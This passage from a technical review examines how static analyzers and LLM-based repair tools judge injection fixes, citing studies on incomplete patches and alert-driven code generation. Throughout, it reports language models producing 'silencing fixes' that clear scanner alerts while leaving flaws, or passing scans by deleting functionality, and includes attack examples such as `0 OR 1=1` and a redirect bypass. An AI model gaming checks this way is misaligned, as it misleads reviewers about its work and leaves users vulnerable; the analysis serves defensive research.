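The researchers exploited the 71 flaws in the last column through the application's own user interface, and the maintainers accepted all 71 reports. Another 15 were exploitable only by an attacker who could write directly to the database. Of the remaining 121, the researchers ruled out script execution in 105 and didn't find a working attack for the other 16.

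In 47 of the 71 exploitable cases (66%), the text had passed through an encoding that didn't suit its position. The other 24 had no sanitization. OpenEMR accounted for 39 of the 71, so these proportions depend heavily on one program.

According to a 2021 Google report quoted in conference slides by Klein and colleagues, bugs in HTML sanitizers accounted for more than half of the root causes of XSS in browser scripts, apparently in Google's own code. This is a share of flaws rather than of sanitizers, so it can be high even if nearly all sanitizers work.

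### Fixes that needed another fix

None of these studies examined why developers added sanitizers, so they can't show how often security patches fail. Researchers usually estimate that by looking for vulnerabilities that developers had to fix more than once.

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected fixes from 682 open-source repositories for 3,094 vulnerabilities on the public CVE list. They searched each project's history for later changes whose description mentioned the CVE identifier or the original fix, and found 682 vulnerabilities with more than one change (the match with the number of repositories is a coincidence).

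A second change doesn't always mean the first one failed. Developers had committed all the changes within 24 hours for 242 of the vulnerabilities, and Li and Paxson treated these as one fix in several pieces. That left 440, or 14.2% of the total. They examined a random sample of 50 and judged 26 of the original fixes incomplete. Extrapolating gives

0.142 × 26/50 ≈ 0.07

so about 7% of security fixes may have been incomplete. A sample of 50 is small, and sampling error alone allows for anything from roughly 5% to 9%. In the sample, the median time until the follow-up fix was 181.5 days.

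Li and Paxson expect the true rate to be higher, because a failed fix counts only if somebody noticed the failure, repaired it and mentioned the link in the project's history. The count could miss PHPMailer's failed fix of December 2016, for example. That fix received its own CVE identifier, so the search would connect it to the second fix only if the second fix's description also mentioned the first vulnerability or its fix.

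The 7% covers every kind of vulnerability, and Li and Paxson didn't break it down by type, so the rate for injection flaws could well be different. They did compare how long different types of flaw stayed in the code before being fixed. The median was at least 230 days for SQL injection and 781 for buffer overflows.

A much larger study found a lower rate. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) collected 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches from the US National Vulnerability Database. The database listed several patches for 1,646 of them, and three researchers read all of those cases. They labeled 641 as incomplete fixes, or 2.6% of the 25,113.

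The gap between 2.6% and 7% is probably due more to method than to better patching. Qi and colleagues relied on the patches listed in the database, whose staff don't usually track a vulnerability after publishing its entry. When Li and Paxson added the projects' own histories to the same kind of data, the share of vulnerabilities with several changes rose from 11.5% to 22%.

A second patch does not necessarily mean the first one failed. According to the manual labels, 830 of the 1,646 records, about half, included separate patches for different branches or projects. Another 30 involved similar code in several places on one branch.

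One of the incomplete fixes resembles an inadequate guard. The Linux file system XFS read a count from disk, and too large a count could cause an overflow. The patch rejected any count above a maximum, but XFS stored the count in a signed variable, so a huge value could turn negative and pass the check. The developers changed the variable's type 18 days later. A reviewer who saw only the new comparison would have had little reason to object.

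### Alerts that disappear from a project's history

Project histories also record when analyzer warnings disappeared. Researchers have used these records to train software that predicts which warnings deserve attention. They assume that a warning was worth acting on if it is missing from a later version and the file still exists, and that it was a false alarm if it is still there.

Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, tested that assumption on FindBugs, a Java analyzer. Two of them independently read the code behind 1,357 warnings that had disappeared and tried to work out why. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

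| Label | Warnings |
| --- | --- |
| Disappeared because of a bug fix | 660 (49%) |
| Unclear | 520 (38%) |
| False alarm | 176 (13%) |

In one of the unclear cases, from the database Apache Derby, FindBugs had recommended a more efficient way to create a number object. The warning disappeared when a developer rewrote the surrounding code to do something else, and nothing suggested the developer had the warning in mind.

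The result also depends on how long the researchers wait. Across eight projects, on average, 40% of a project's warnings had disappeared after two years and 54% after four. The same warning could therefore count as a false alarm in one study and as a fixed bug in a study that waits longer.

The study doesn't show that about half of all cleared alerts are real fixes. Kang and colleagues looked at general Java warnings, many of which have nothing to do with security. More importantly, they asked why a warning had gone away, but didn't test whether the defect had gone too. If a developer added `escapeQuotes` to the order lookup in response to an alert, the change would look like a bug fix and could be counted in the 49%.

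None of the studies above measures the remaining-flaw rate. The closest figure comes from DjangoChecker, where about 12% of the sanitized flows had a sanitizer that didn't suit the position. A conventional taint tool would not have flagged any of those flows. But none of them had necessarily triggered an earlier alert, and most of the errors didn't let an attacker run a script.

The other two rates don't show how many flaws remain after developers clear alerts either. Suppose developers clear 100 alerts for real SQL injection flaws, 70 by using parameters correctly and 30 by adding an escaping function. If one in eight of those functions is inadequate, as in the website study, about four flaws remain. If half are inadequate because the developers picked whatever made the alert go away, 15 remain. The number depends on how developers clear alerts and how well they choose sanitizers when an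 alert prompts them, and these studies measured neither.

To measure directly how often fixes are inadequate, researchers would take injection alerts that pointed to real flaws and later closed, then check whether each patched sink was still vulnerable in the version of the program from just after the alert closed. Waiting for a second patch isn't a good substitute, because developers have less reason to look at the code again once the alert has cleared.

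## Why do repair tools accept a fix when the alert disappears?

Several companies now sell tools that use a language model to write a fix for an alert. Before showing the patch to a developer, the tool usually reruns the analyzer and discards the patch if the alert is still there. Because the same analyzer is used to raise the alert and to check the fix, a patch can pass by silencing the alert without removing the vulnerability. Vendors still have good reasons to check patches this way.

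### The case for scanning again

To test a fix for the order lookup by attacking it, a tool has to start the server, connect it to a database, fill the database with orders and send `0 OR 1=1`. It also needs the number of orders that a normal request returns. Other alerts are in code that an attack can reach only after a login, or in a library that has no server. Rerunning the analyzer requires only the source code and sometimes a build, which the project has already set up.

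Testing a fix with an attack also requires someone to write the attack. Snyk (2026) compared how well language models fix vulnerabilities, using about 150 code samples with two human-verified tests each, one for the vulnerability and one for the code's normal behavior. That's manageable for a benchmark, but a company with a thousand open alerts would need a thousand such pairs. The analyzer can recheck any alert it raised without a new test, because the rule already exists.

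A new scan also catches patches that don't go far enough. Suppose the shop accepts the order number from either the address or a form, and a patch converts only the first one to an integer:

```js
const id = parseInt(req.query.id) || req.body.id;
const q = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + id;
```

The path from `req.body.id` still doesn't pass through a sanitizer, so the alert stays and the tool rejects the patch. The patch would have passed an exploit test that attacks only the address. The analyzer checks every path it can follow, including ones a tester might not think of.

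For many issues, the goal is to remove the condition that triggers the alert. SonarQube, for example, flags duplicated text constants and unused variables, and a patch that leaves no duplicates has fixed the duplication by definition. A repair tool that handles hundreds of these issues can reasonably rely on a clean scan. Repair tools check injection fixes the same way, although a clean scan is much weaker evidence that the vulnerability is gone.

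Finally, a repair tool has to check that the alert is gone, whatever else it checks. An open alert may block the change, so few developers would want a patch that leaves it open.

### What the products check

GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes a typical process in which a developer assigns an alert to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. The agent explores the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns the analysis to confirm that the alert closes, trying again if necessary. It then opens a draft pull request that explains why the fix closes the alert and lists the validation steps, so most of the evidence a reviewer gets is about whether the alert closes.

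Agentic autofix accepts alerts from CodeQL and from other companies' scanners, but it can't check every fix equally well. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, Copilot validates fixes with CodeQL's `code-scanning` query suite. It therefore can't confirm a fix for an alert from a project's custom queries or from the `security-extended` suite, and GitHub doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for other companies' alerts. Suppose a team has written its own query for an in-house database library. If the `code-scanning` suite raised no alert on that code before the patch, a clean result afterwards isn't evidence that the patch worked.

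Microsoft's *Copilot Autofix for code scanning* covers a similar product for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's development platform. It says that after a developer merges the fix and the next scan finishes, the alert closes "if the fix removes the underlying vulnerability". But the scan can only detect whether the alert condition still holds, so the escaping patch could close the alert too. Microsoft also warns that suggested fixes may not be correct, complete or secure, so that condition is probably just loosely worded.

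Snyk's Agent Fix generates several candidate fixes for each alert, guiding its model with examples from a database of more than 35,000 fixes written by experts. According to Snyk's *Fix code vulnerabilities automatically*, the company's static analyzer then checks that the vulnerability is gone and that the candidate hasn't introduced a new one. If a candidate fails, the tool feeds the error back to the model and tries again. If it never produces an acceptable fix, developers don't see a suggestion. The median fix takes less than eight seconds, though some requests with several retries take up to two minutes.

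SonarSource (Sonar) has a similar rule. Sonar's *Remediation Agent* explains that the tool opens a pull request for a fix only if its analyzer confirms that the original issue is gone and no new one has appeared. Sonar advertises that the agent "proves the fix works" and that the engine that found the issue also validates the change. Using the same engine is a weakness for injection flaws, because the second scan relies on the same list of sanitizers as the first. If that list contains an inadequate function, a patch that calls it will pass every time.

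Mirchev, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2026) describe in *AutoCodeRover* how they adapted an earlier research agent of that name to work with SonarQube. The original agent writes a test that reproduces a reported bug and runs the test on each patch. The SonarQube version instead validates patches with the analyzer, which they call an "oracle". They claim only that a patch is "plausible" if it keeps the file's syntax valid, causes no regressions and resolves at least one issue in its group. Each taint alert forms its own group because it may need context from several places in the code. If issues remain after one round, the agent starts another, up to a fixed limit.

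The agent discards any patch that uses a non-standard library or an unknown import, which could limit the injection fixes it can offer. This is a security precaution, because language models sometimes import packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. Mirchev and colleagues acknowledge that some security rules may require external imports. If the best fix for an XSS alert is a well-tested sanitization library, the agent may have to write its own sanitizer instead, and a new scan may not show whether it is adequate.

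Vendors check proposed fixes in different ways. GitLab's *Agentic SAST Vulnerability Resolution* describes a tool that gives each fix a confidence score and leaves the decision to reviewers. (SAST stands for static application security testing.) GitLab (2026) adds that the tool first validates fixes "through automated testing". CodeMender, the repair tool described in Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*, reruns a working exploit against the patched program.

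### GitHub's test harness

Vendors also need a way to measure whether their tools are improving. GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* described the company's method in 2024, when autofix was still in beta. For JavaScript and TypeScript, the team collected more than 1,400 alerts from 63 CodeQL queries, all in open-source code that the projects' own tests covered. It applied each generated fix to a copy of the project and counted the fix as successful if it met four conditions:

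- The CodeQL alert was gone.
- CodeQL raised no new alerts.
- The code had no syntax errors.
- The results of the project's tests were unchanged.

This is stricter than a new scan alone. A patch that deleted the order lookup would clear the alert, but it should fail any test that looks up an order. The escaping patch would probably meet all four conditions if CodeQL accepted `escapeQuotes`, because the lookup would still return order 17 as before and few projects have a test that sends `0 OR 1=1`.

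GitHub reported that working with this harness tripled the success rate and cut the computation needed to a sixth. Because fixes that only silenced the alert could count as successes, the tool didn't necessarily remove three times as many vulnerabilities. The team also adjusted its prompts to raise the success rate, which could have favored prompts that produced more of these fixes. It did check some results by hand, partly to find out whether the automated scoring was accurate.

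According to GitHub's application card for its security features, the current harness has more than 2,300 alerts and applies the same four checks. GitHub also spot-checks many of the successful fixes, but the card doesn't include the number found to be inadequate, which is needed to estimate how many flaws remain. GitHub warns in the card that a suggested fix may remove only part of the vulnerability or none of it.

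### What retrying does to the accepted patches

When a tool retries failed patches, it can increase the share of silencing fixes among those it accepts, even if the model doesn't get any worse. The following example uses invented figures. Suppose a tool works on 100 easy alerts and 100 hard ones, all for real vulnerabilities. Each attempt has one of three outcomes:

| | Real fix | Silencing fix | Visible failure |
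| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy alert | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Hard alert | 10% | 20% | 70% |

A visible failure is a patch that the tool rejects, usually because the alert is still there. The first round produces 95 accepted patches for the easy alerts, 5 of them false. It produces 30 for the hard alerts, 20 of them false. The false share is

(5 + 20) / (95 + 30) = 25/125 = 20%

Only 100 of the 200 first attempts are real fixes, so a developer who accepted every patch would be right half the time. The new scan lets the tool reject the 75 visible failures, and 80% of the remaining patches are real fixes.

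Now suppose the tool retries those 75 alerts until every one clears. Call the chance of a real fix *r* and the chance of a silencing fix *s*. If every attempt has the same chances, the accepted patch for an alert is false with probability *s*/(*r* + *s*), however many attempts it takes. That's 5/95, or about 5.3%, for an easy alert and 20/30, or about 66.7%, for a hard one. With equal numbers of each, the false share is

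(5.3% + 66.7%) / 2 = 36%

Retrying changes which alerts have accepted patches, though it doesn't change the odds for any single alert. Hard alerts account for 30 of the 125 patches accepted in the first round, but for half of all patches once every alert has cleared.

Most of the increase comes early. With a limit of *k* attempts, the tool clears 1 − *f*ᵏ of the alerts of each kind, where *f* is the chance of a visible failure:

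| Attempts allowed | Real fixes | Silencing fixes | False share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| 2 | 112 | 39 | 26% |
| 3 | 117 | 49 | 30% |
| 5 | 122 | 61 | 33% |
| No limit | 128 | 72 | 36% |

Generating several candidates at once and picking one at random from those that clear the alert gives the same result.

The effect of retrying also depends on the mix of alerts. With four easy alerts for every hard one, retrying raises the false share from about 10% to about 18%. If all alerts were equally difficult, retrying would produce more patches but leave the false share unchanged.

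Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in ordinary programming tasks. They had language models generate 200 solutions to each task in the HumanEval benchmark, accepted the first one that passed a small set of tests and then checked it against a much larger set. The more attempts they allowed, the larger the share of accepted solutions that failed the larger set. Their explanation, as in the example, is that the models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts and false solutions are more common on the hard tasks that remain. The share rose steeply for one Llama model and gradually for the Code Llama models.

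Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then had human experts judge a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% of the sampled answers to problems that took up to two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Neither study tested security patches, so the percentages don't apply to them. But a taint analyzer is also an imperfect checker, and some alerts are surely harder to fix than others.

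These results suggest that a repair tool should show reviewers how many attempts a patch took. In the invented example, 20% of the patches accepted on the first attempt are false, compared with about 55% of those accepted on the second and 66% on the third. A reviewer with limited time could start with the patches that took several attempts.

### When to stop

In the example, retrying without a limit adds 28 real fixes and 47 silencing fixes. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how much harm a silencing fix does. It leaves the code as vulnerable as before but removes the alert that might have prompted somebody to repair it. Little is lost if nobody was going to act on the alert, but if a security engineer would have handled it next week, the silencing fix may leave the shop exposed for years.

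Suppose a silencing fix does as much harm as a real fix does good, and an alert that stays open counts as zero. One attempt then gives a net score of 100 − 25 = 75, two attempts give about 72, and unlimited retries give 56, so the tool should stop after the first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues did a similar calculation with their measured results. When a false solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing time was free. They note that the harm may be much greater in security-sensitive software, where a bug can become an exploitable vulnerability.

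A tool can use different attempt limits for different alerts. In the example, every attempt at an easy alert is worthwhile, but even the first attempt at a hard one does more harm than good on this scoring, because it's twice as likely to produce a silencing fix as a real one. Easy and hard alerts are difficult to tell apart in advance, but a failed first attempt strongly suggests that an alert is hard. Of the 75 alerts that remain after the first round, 70 are hard.

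### When the analyzer guides the next attempt

The 36% figure assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the chances on the next try. In practice it often does, because a model that sees the same code and instructions may make the same mistake again. If it repeated every failed patch exactly, retrying would clear no more alerts and the false share would stay at 20%.

Commercial tools also change the instructions between attempts. Alessi writes in *Announcing Agent Fix* that Snyk's tool analyzes each failure and adds "tailored guidance" to later attempts. In the example, such feedback can affect only the 75 alerts that remain after the first round. If every later patch were a real fix, the only silencing fixes among the 200 accepted patches would be the 25 from the first round, or 12.5%. If every later patch were a silencing fix, the total would be 100 silencing fixes, or 50%. Feedback could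 therefore lead to a smaller share of silencing fixes than stopping after one attempt, or a much larger share than retrying without feedback.

Feedback can help the model correct the patch that missed `req.body.id`. The analyzer reports a path from that form field to the query, which identifies the input the model overlooked. The model might then convert both values to integers or replace the concatenation with a parameter.

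But suppose the first patch passes the order number through a sound in-house function that rejects anything except digits, and the analyzer has no entry for that function. The patch removes the vulnerability, but the alert stays open and the tool prompts the model to try again. If the model then replaces the function with `escapeQuotes`, which is on the analyzer's list, the alert closes, and the feedback has led the model to replace a real fix with a silencing fix. The calculation above excludes this case because it is based on the assumption that every real fix clears the alert.

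If the tool's only feedback is that the alert is still open, the model can try one function after another until the alert disappears. For a SQL injection alert, the tool could instead prompt the model to pass the value as a query parameter, which rules out trying another escaping function.

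## How often do machine-written fixes clear the alert and leave the flaw?

To count the silencing fixes that a repair tool accepts, researchers have to judge the patched code without the analyzer that guided the model. Lunghi and colleagues did this for Python programs that models wrote with an analyzer's help. This was the experiment in which models removed a server setting that the task required. The programs were new code, and most of the alerts didn't concern injection, so the results don't transfer directly to repair tools. But the researchers judged the same programs in two independent ways and tracked what happened after individual alerts.

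### Seven strategies and a separate judge

The researchers gave three language models the same programming tasks and compared seven strategies. The baseline had no guidance. In Self-Refine, the model criticized and rewrote its own code without an analyzer. FDSP showed the model a report from Bandit, a security scanner for Python, and asked for candidate fixes until Bandit reported nothing. A variant of FDSP used Semgrep instead. PromSec did not show the model the report, but used Bandit's count of problem types as a target for automatic rewriting.

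The two remaining strategies, Comment and Steering, were new, and both interrupt the model while it is writing. Steering runs Semgrep after every finished line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt. The model continues from there, with at most five interruptions per program. Comment works similarly but puts the alert's message into the code as a comment.

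Each benchmark had its own way of judging security:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Who or what judges security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests |
| BaxBench | 84 | Attacks on the running server |
| RiskyPy | 73 | A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 |

RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution, so it is the benchmark where an analyzer can help most.

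### Twelve gains by one measure, two by the other

Four of the strategies (Comment, Steering and both versions of FDSP) pass an analyzer's findings to the model, which gives 12 comparisons on RiskyPy across three models. In all 12, guidance significantly raised the share of programs that worked and drew no alert from Semgrep or Bandit. The independent judge confirmed a significant gain in working, secure programs in only 2 of them.

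The table shows each change from the baseline in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for working programs without alerts, and the second is for working programs that the judge rated secure. Asterisks mark the two confirmed gains.

| Strategy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDSP | +27.4 / −4.1 | +27.9 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7* |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 | +48.4 / +9.1 |
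| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +28.8 / +0.5 | +12.3 / −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +25.1 / −4.1 | +47.0 / +11.9* |

The share of working, secure programs fell in seven of the ten unconfirmed comparisons, though never significantly. With only 73 tasks, the experiment could also miss a modest gain, such as DeepSeek's 9.1 points. DeepSeek gained 11.0 points with Self-Refine, without any analyzer, so much of the improvement may come from making the model look at its code again.

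False alarms could produce most of the gap between the two measures, so the gap can't be taken as the amount of silencing. Across three runs, DeepSeek wrote 219 unguided programs for RiskyPy, of which 211 worked. According to the published rates, the analyzers flagged about 189 of those, and the judge rated about 99 of the flagged programs secure. A strategy that only cleared the alerts on those 99 programs would raise the alert-free share by 45 points, almost as much as Steering did, without making any program safer or hiding any flaw.

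Broken programs also widen the gap. Steering raised the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs that the judge considered secure from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share that worked fell from 82.6% to 62.6%. The combined rate of secure, working programs therefore fell.

### What happened after each alert

A better measure of silencing comes from the individual alerts. For each program written with Steering, Lunghi and colleagues took every Semgrep rule that had interrupted the model and compared the result with the unguided program for the same task. They gave each case the first of these labels that applied:

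- Did nothing: the rule still raises an alert, or the unguided program was already secure.
- Broke: the guided program doesn't work, although the unguided one did.
- Already broken: the unguided program didn't work either.
- Silenced: the alert is gone and the program works, but it is still insecure.
- Solved: the alert is gone, and the program works and is secure.

Alerts on programs that were secure from the start fall under "did nothing", so they can't inflate the silenced count.

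On RiskyPy, between 8.6% and 12.1% of cases were silenced, depending on the model. Those percentages include all the alerts that never cleared. A developer who sees a patch only after a clean scan needs to know how many of the cleared cases are still insecure, which is silenced / (silenced + solved). The published counts for all three benchmarks together give these shares:

| Model | All cases | Solved | Silenced | Silenced share of the two |
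| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 106 | 1 | 9 | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 320 | 15 | 20 | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 354 | 64 | 28 | 28 of 92 (30%) |

The models silenced alerts about equally often, in 6% to 9% of all cases. DeepSeek has the lowest share in the last column because it solved far more cases. If that pattern holds for repair, a cleared alert from a better model is more trustworthy mainly because the model produces more real fixes, and the number of silencing fixes may not fall.

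The 90% figure is based on ten cases. The counts for the other two models combine three runs of the same tasks, so some of those cases are near-duplicates.

These shares are also upper bounds, because a case inherits the verdict on the whole program. Suppose a program parses XML with an unsafe parser and also stores passwords badly. If the model switches to a safe parser and leaves the passwords alone, the XML alert counts as silenced, although the model fixed exactly what the alert was about. This could explain many of the cases in the first row below, where the recommended fix is to swap one parser for another:

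| What the rule flags | Solved | Silenced | Silenced share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python's standard XML parser | 39 | 34 | 47% |
| Running text as code (`eval`, `exec`) | 23 | 10 | 30% |
| Running a command through a shell | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| Loading objects with `pickle` | 11 | 5 | 31% |
| Requesting an address built at runtime | 2 | 4 | 67% |

The `eval`, `exec` and shell rules are the closest to injection. They account for 14 silenced cases and 28 solved ones, so one in three was silenced. None of the rules that interrupted a model concerned SQL.

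### How reliable is the judge?

On RiskyPy, a language model, GPT-5.1, judges whether each program is secure. Two experts labeled the same 50 programs and agreed on 33 (66%). One considered 30 programs secure and the other only 17, so they seem to have disagreed mostly about how strict to be. GPT-5.1's verdicts matched the two experts' labels on 74% and 72% of the programs, and on 85% of the 33 where the experts agreed. The model is about as good a judge as another expert, but a stricter judge would reclassify some solved cases as silenced.

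OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the recommended fixes that Steering showed to the models. A judge model from the same family might be more likely to approve code that follows those recommendations, which would understate the share of fixes that clear the alert but leave the flaw.

### A pattern is not a taint path

The experiment has another limit that matters more for injection fixes. Semgrep and Bandit were mostly matching patterns in the code, and Lunghi and colleagues left out CodeQL because it is too slow to run after every line. A pattern rule reacts to edits differently from a taint rule. Take a program that pings a host named by the user, and a rule that looks for `shell=True`:

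```python
# flagged
subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)

# still flagged, although no second command can start
subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + shlex.quote(host), shell=True)

# not flagged, same flaw as the original
subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", "ping -c 1 " + host])
```

Under this rule, even an adequate sanitizer doesn't clear the alert. To clear it, the model has to change the form of the call, which it can do without removing the shell. A taint analyzer that lists `shlex.quote` as a sanitizer would accept the second version. If it also treats commands passed to `sh -c` as sinks, it would flag the third. So the silenced cases show that models clear alerts on programs that stay insecure, but they can't show how often a model would do so with an inadequate sanitizer.

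### How much a clean scan tells you

The other way to study the problem is to measure how often a program with a clean scan is actually secure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had people judge 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each meant to provoke one particular weakness. The model had already criticized and revised its code without help from an analyzer. One reviewer labeled every sample, a second independently labeled one per task, and their agreement was very high.

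The reviewers found the intended weakness in 39% of the samples and considered the other 61% secure. CodeQL classified 80% as secure and Semgrep 60%. Semgrep's total is close to the reviewers' only because its false alarms and missed weaknesses nearly cancel out. According to the paper, Semgrep's results matched the reviewers' labels on 65% of samples and CodeQL's on 61%. A tool that classified every sample as secure would also have matched 61%.

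The paper's other figures imply slightly different agreement rates, about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, so it's unclear which tool did better. Those other figures are recall *R*, the share of flawed samples that the tool flags, and precision *P*, the share of flagged samples that really have the flaw. They also give the number that matters for a clean scan. If a share *p* of all samples has the flaw, the share of unflagged samples that still have it is

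*p*(1 − *R*) / (1 − *pR*/*P*)

For CodeQL, *R* is 0.34 and *P* is 0.67, so the result is 0.39 × 0.66 / (1 − 0.198), or about 32%. The same calculation works for the unguided DeepSeek programs in the previous experiment:

| Code | Analyzer | Flawed, all samples | Flawed, clean scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o samples | CodeQL | 39% | 32% |
| GPT-4o samples | Semgrep | 39% | 30% |
| DeepSeek on RiskyPy | Semgrep and Bandit | 45% | 27% |
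| DeepSeek on BaxBench | Semgrep and Bandit | 41% | 42% |
| DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus | Semgrep and Bandit | 62% | 61% |

The last three rows cover only programs that worked. On BaxBench and SecEvalPlus, a clean scan gave practically no information about whether a program was exploitable. The analyzers flagged only 3.5% of these working programs on SecEvalPlus, so there was rarely an alert to clear. On BaxBench they flagged 34%, but the most frequent alert was about the server setting that the tasks required, and flagged programs were no more likely to be exploitable than the rest. The RiskyPy figure looks better, but it is based on 22 programs with clean scans.

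The model wrote all of these samples without seeing any alerts. A clean scan should be weaker evidence when a tool has retried until it got one.

Firouzi and Ghafari also found a guard that could be bypassed. For a task involving redirects, GPT-4o often proposed a regular expression meant to restrict them to `example.com`, and neither analyzer flagged it. But the check may accept `https://example.com@evil.com`, where `example.com` is only a user name and the browser goes to `evil.com`. When the researchers mentioned open redirects or encoding tricks in the prompt, the model found and fixed the remaining problems.

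### Code that passes because it does nothing

A program can also get a clean scan by leaving out the dangerous part. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, found this in code produced with four methods for making models write safer code. These methods retrain the model, rewrite its prompt or influence which words it outputs.

In one task, the model had to create a folder, write a random digit to each of several files and reset the read position in each. The unmodified model's program worked but didn't check the folder's path. After the researchers applied a method called CodeGuard+, the new program contained only the imports, the function header and a return statement, so it had no path traversal flaw but also created no files.

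The researchers inspected 183 cases in which a method had turned working code into code that passed the analyzers but no longer worked. In 143 of them, the vulnerable code was missing, with the share ranging from 60% to 92% depending on the method. In another 8, the code still contained a flaw that the analyzers had missed.

CodeQL rated nearly all the programs secure, including those from models without any of the four methods, while Bearer and Bandit gave scores about 25% lower for most models. A manual check of 44 programs found that the three analyzers missed flaws in 12 to 19 of them. One program that CodeQL passed runs a user-supplied shell script with no checks. Some of these misses may be due to the benchmark, whose tasks are to write isolated functions. CodeQL may not treat an ordinary function argument as a taint source, but it might flag the same function in a complete web application,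 where the script arrives in a request.

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) ran three of the same methods on tasks with tests for both function and security. CodeQL classified 64.8% to 98.5% of the outputs as secure, but only 3.0% to 13.3% passed the tests. Broken code accounts for much of that difference, and the underlying models are old. PromSec, which repairs code until Bandit raises no alerts or it runs out of attempts, had the highest CodeQL score, but 60% of its programs didn't run.

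The researchers then reversed the security advice in the prompts, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". PromSec's CodeQL score rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.4%, so the bad advice would have seemed harmless to anyone tracking only that score. But the share of its programs that passed the tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%.

*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller version of the same gap with a newer method, which uses an analyzer to find risky parts of a program while the model is still filling it in. The share of secure programs rose from 54.7% to 80.7%, but the share that were both secure and working rose only from 14.7% to 24.7%.

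### Training on alerts

Some researchers use analyzers to train models as well as to guide them. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts programming problems and training strengthens whatever scores well. The reward is lower for code that passes the tests but triggers serious static-analysis findings.

If the reward came from a taint analyzer that accepts `escapeQuotes`, the parameter patch and the escaping patch would get the same score, so training would not favor the parameter patch. If the model already wrote escaping functions more often, training could strengthen that tendency.

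In the position paper *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue that training against analyzers encourages this kind of shortcut. Their example is HexaCoder, which uses CodeQL to produce examples of secure code for training. If CodeQL wrongly passes an example, the model learns from insecure code labeled as secure. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't measure it, but it does print a generated login function that unpacks a token from the request with `pickle`, which lets an attacker run code on the server. Bandit flags the function and CodeQL doesn't, apparently because CodeQL loses the taint flow inside an error-handling block.

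### The count that's missing

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which a model fixes flagged injection flaws and researchers count the alerts cleared by an inadequate sanitizer, although several come close.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) had GPT-4 patch path traversal flaws in projects on GitHub. One of its checks was a custom CodeQL rule that counted calls to `includes` on the requested path. If the patched code had more of them than the original, the rule took this as a sign that the model had added a sanitizer. This line would have satisfied the rule:

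```js
if (pathname.includes("admin")) return res.sendStatus(403);
```

This patch does nothing about `../`. The researchers also sent malicious requests to the patched server and required it to block them, so a patch like this should have failed overall. The number of patches that passed the counting rule but did not block the attack would be a good estimate of how often models add inadequate guards, at least for this flaw.

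*PredicateFix* (2025), which repairs CodeQL alerts with a language model, calls a repair "successful" if the alert disappears and "correct" only if the fix is acceptable. The researchers had to make the same distinction when building their benchmark from commits after which a CodeQL alert had disappeared. They discarded 13 because an irrelevant change had cleared the alert by accident, for example by switching to a library function that CodeQL doesn't cover.

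Other studies use methods that can't reveal a silencing fix. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) examined patches for more than 20,000 reported issues in Python projects and manually confirmed 135 new vulnerabilities in the patches written by Llama 3.3, compared with 12 in the developers' own. They inspected a file only if at least two of three analyzers had reported something new in it. A flaw behind a function that the analyzers treat as safe produces no finding, so nobody would have looked at it and the 135 would not include it.

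Studies that attack the patched program can show whether the flaw remains, but they usually leave out the analyzer. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 24.8% of model-written security patches were fully correct, while another 10.3% passed the functional tests but remained exploitable. About 29% of the patches that kept the program working therefore left the vulnerability in place. For input validation flaws, 95% of the patches compiled, but none fixed the flaw. Some of these failed patches might have cleared an alert.

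Cao and colleagues ran CodeQL on real vulnerabilities, but they used their model to hide the flaws by routing data around CodeQL's models of library code.

Researchers could isolate the role of sanitizers with one extra scan. After a model has cleared a set of alerts, they would rerun the analyzer on the patched code with its list of sanitizers and guards turned off. If an alert returns, something on that list had suppressed it, and a reviewer can check whether that sanitizer or guard is adequate for the sink. If it doesn't return, the model parameterized the query, deleted it, or broke the taint path in some other way. Repeating the experiment with a model that never sees the analyzer's output would show whether that feedback leads models to choose worse sanitizers.

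## Can program analysis show that a sanitizer is adequate for its sink?

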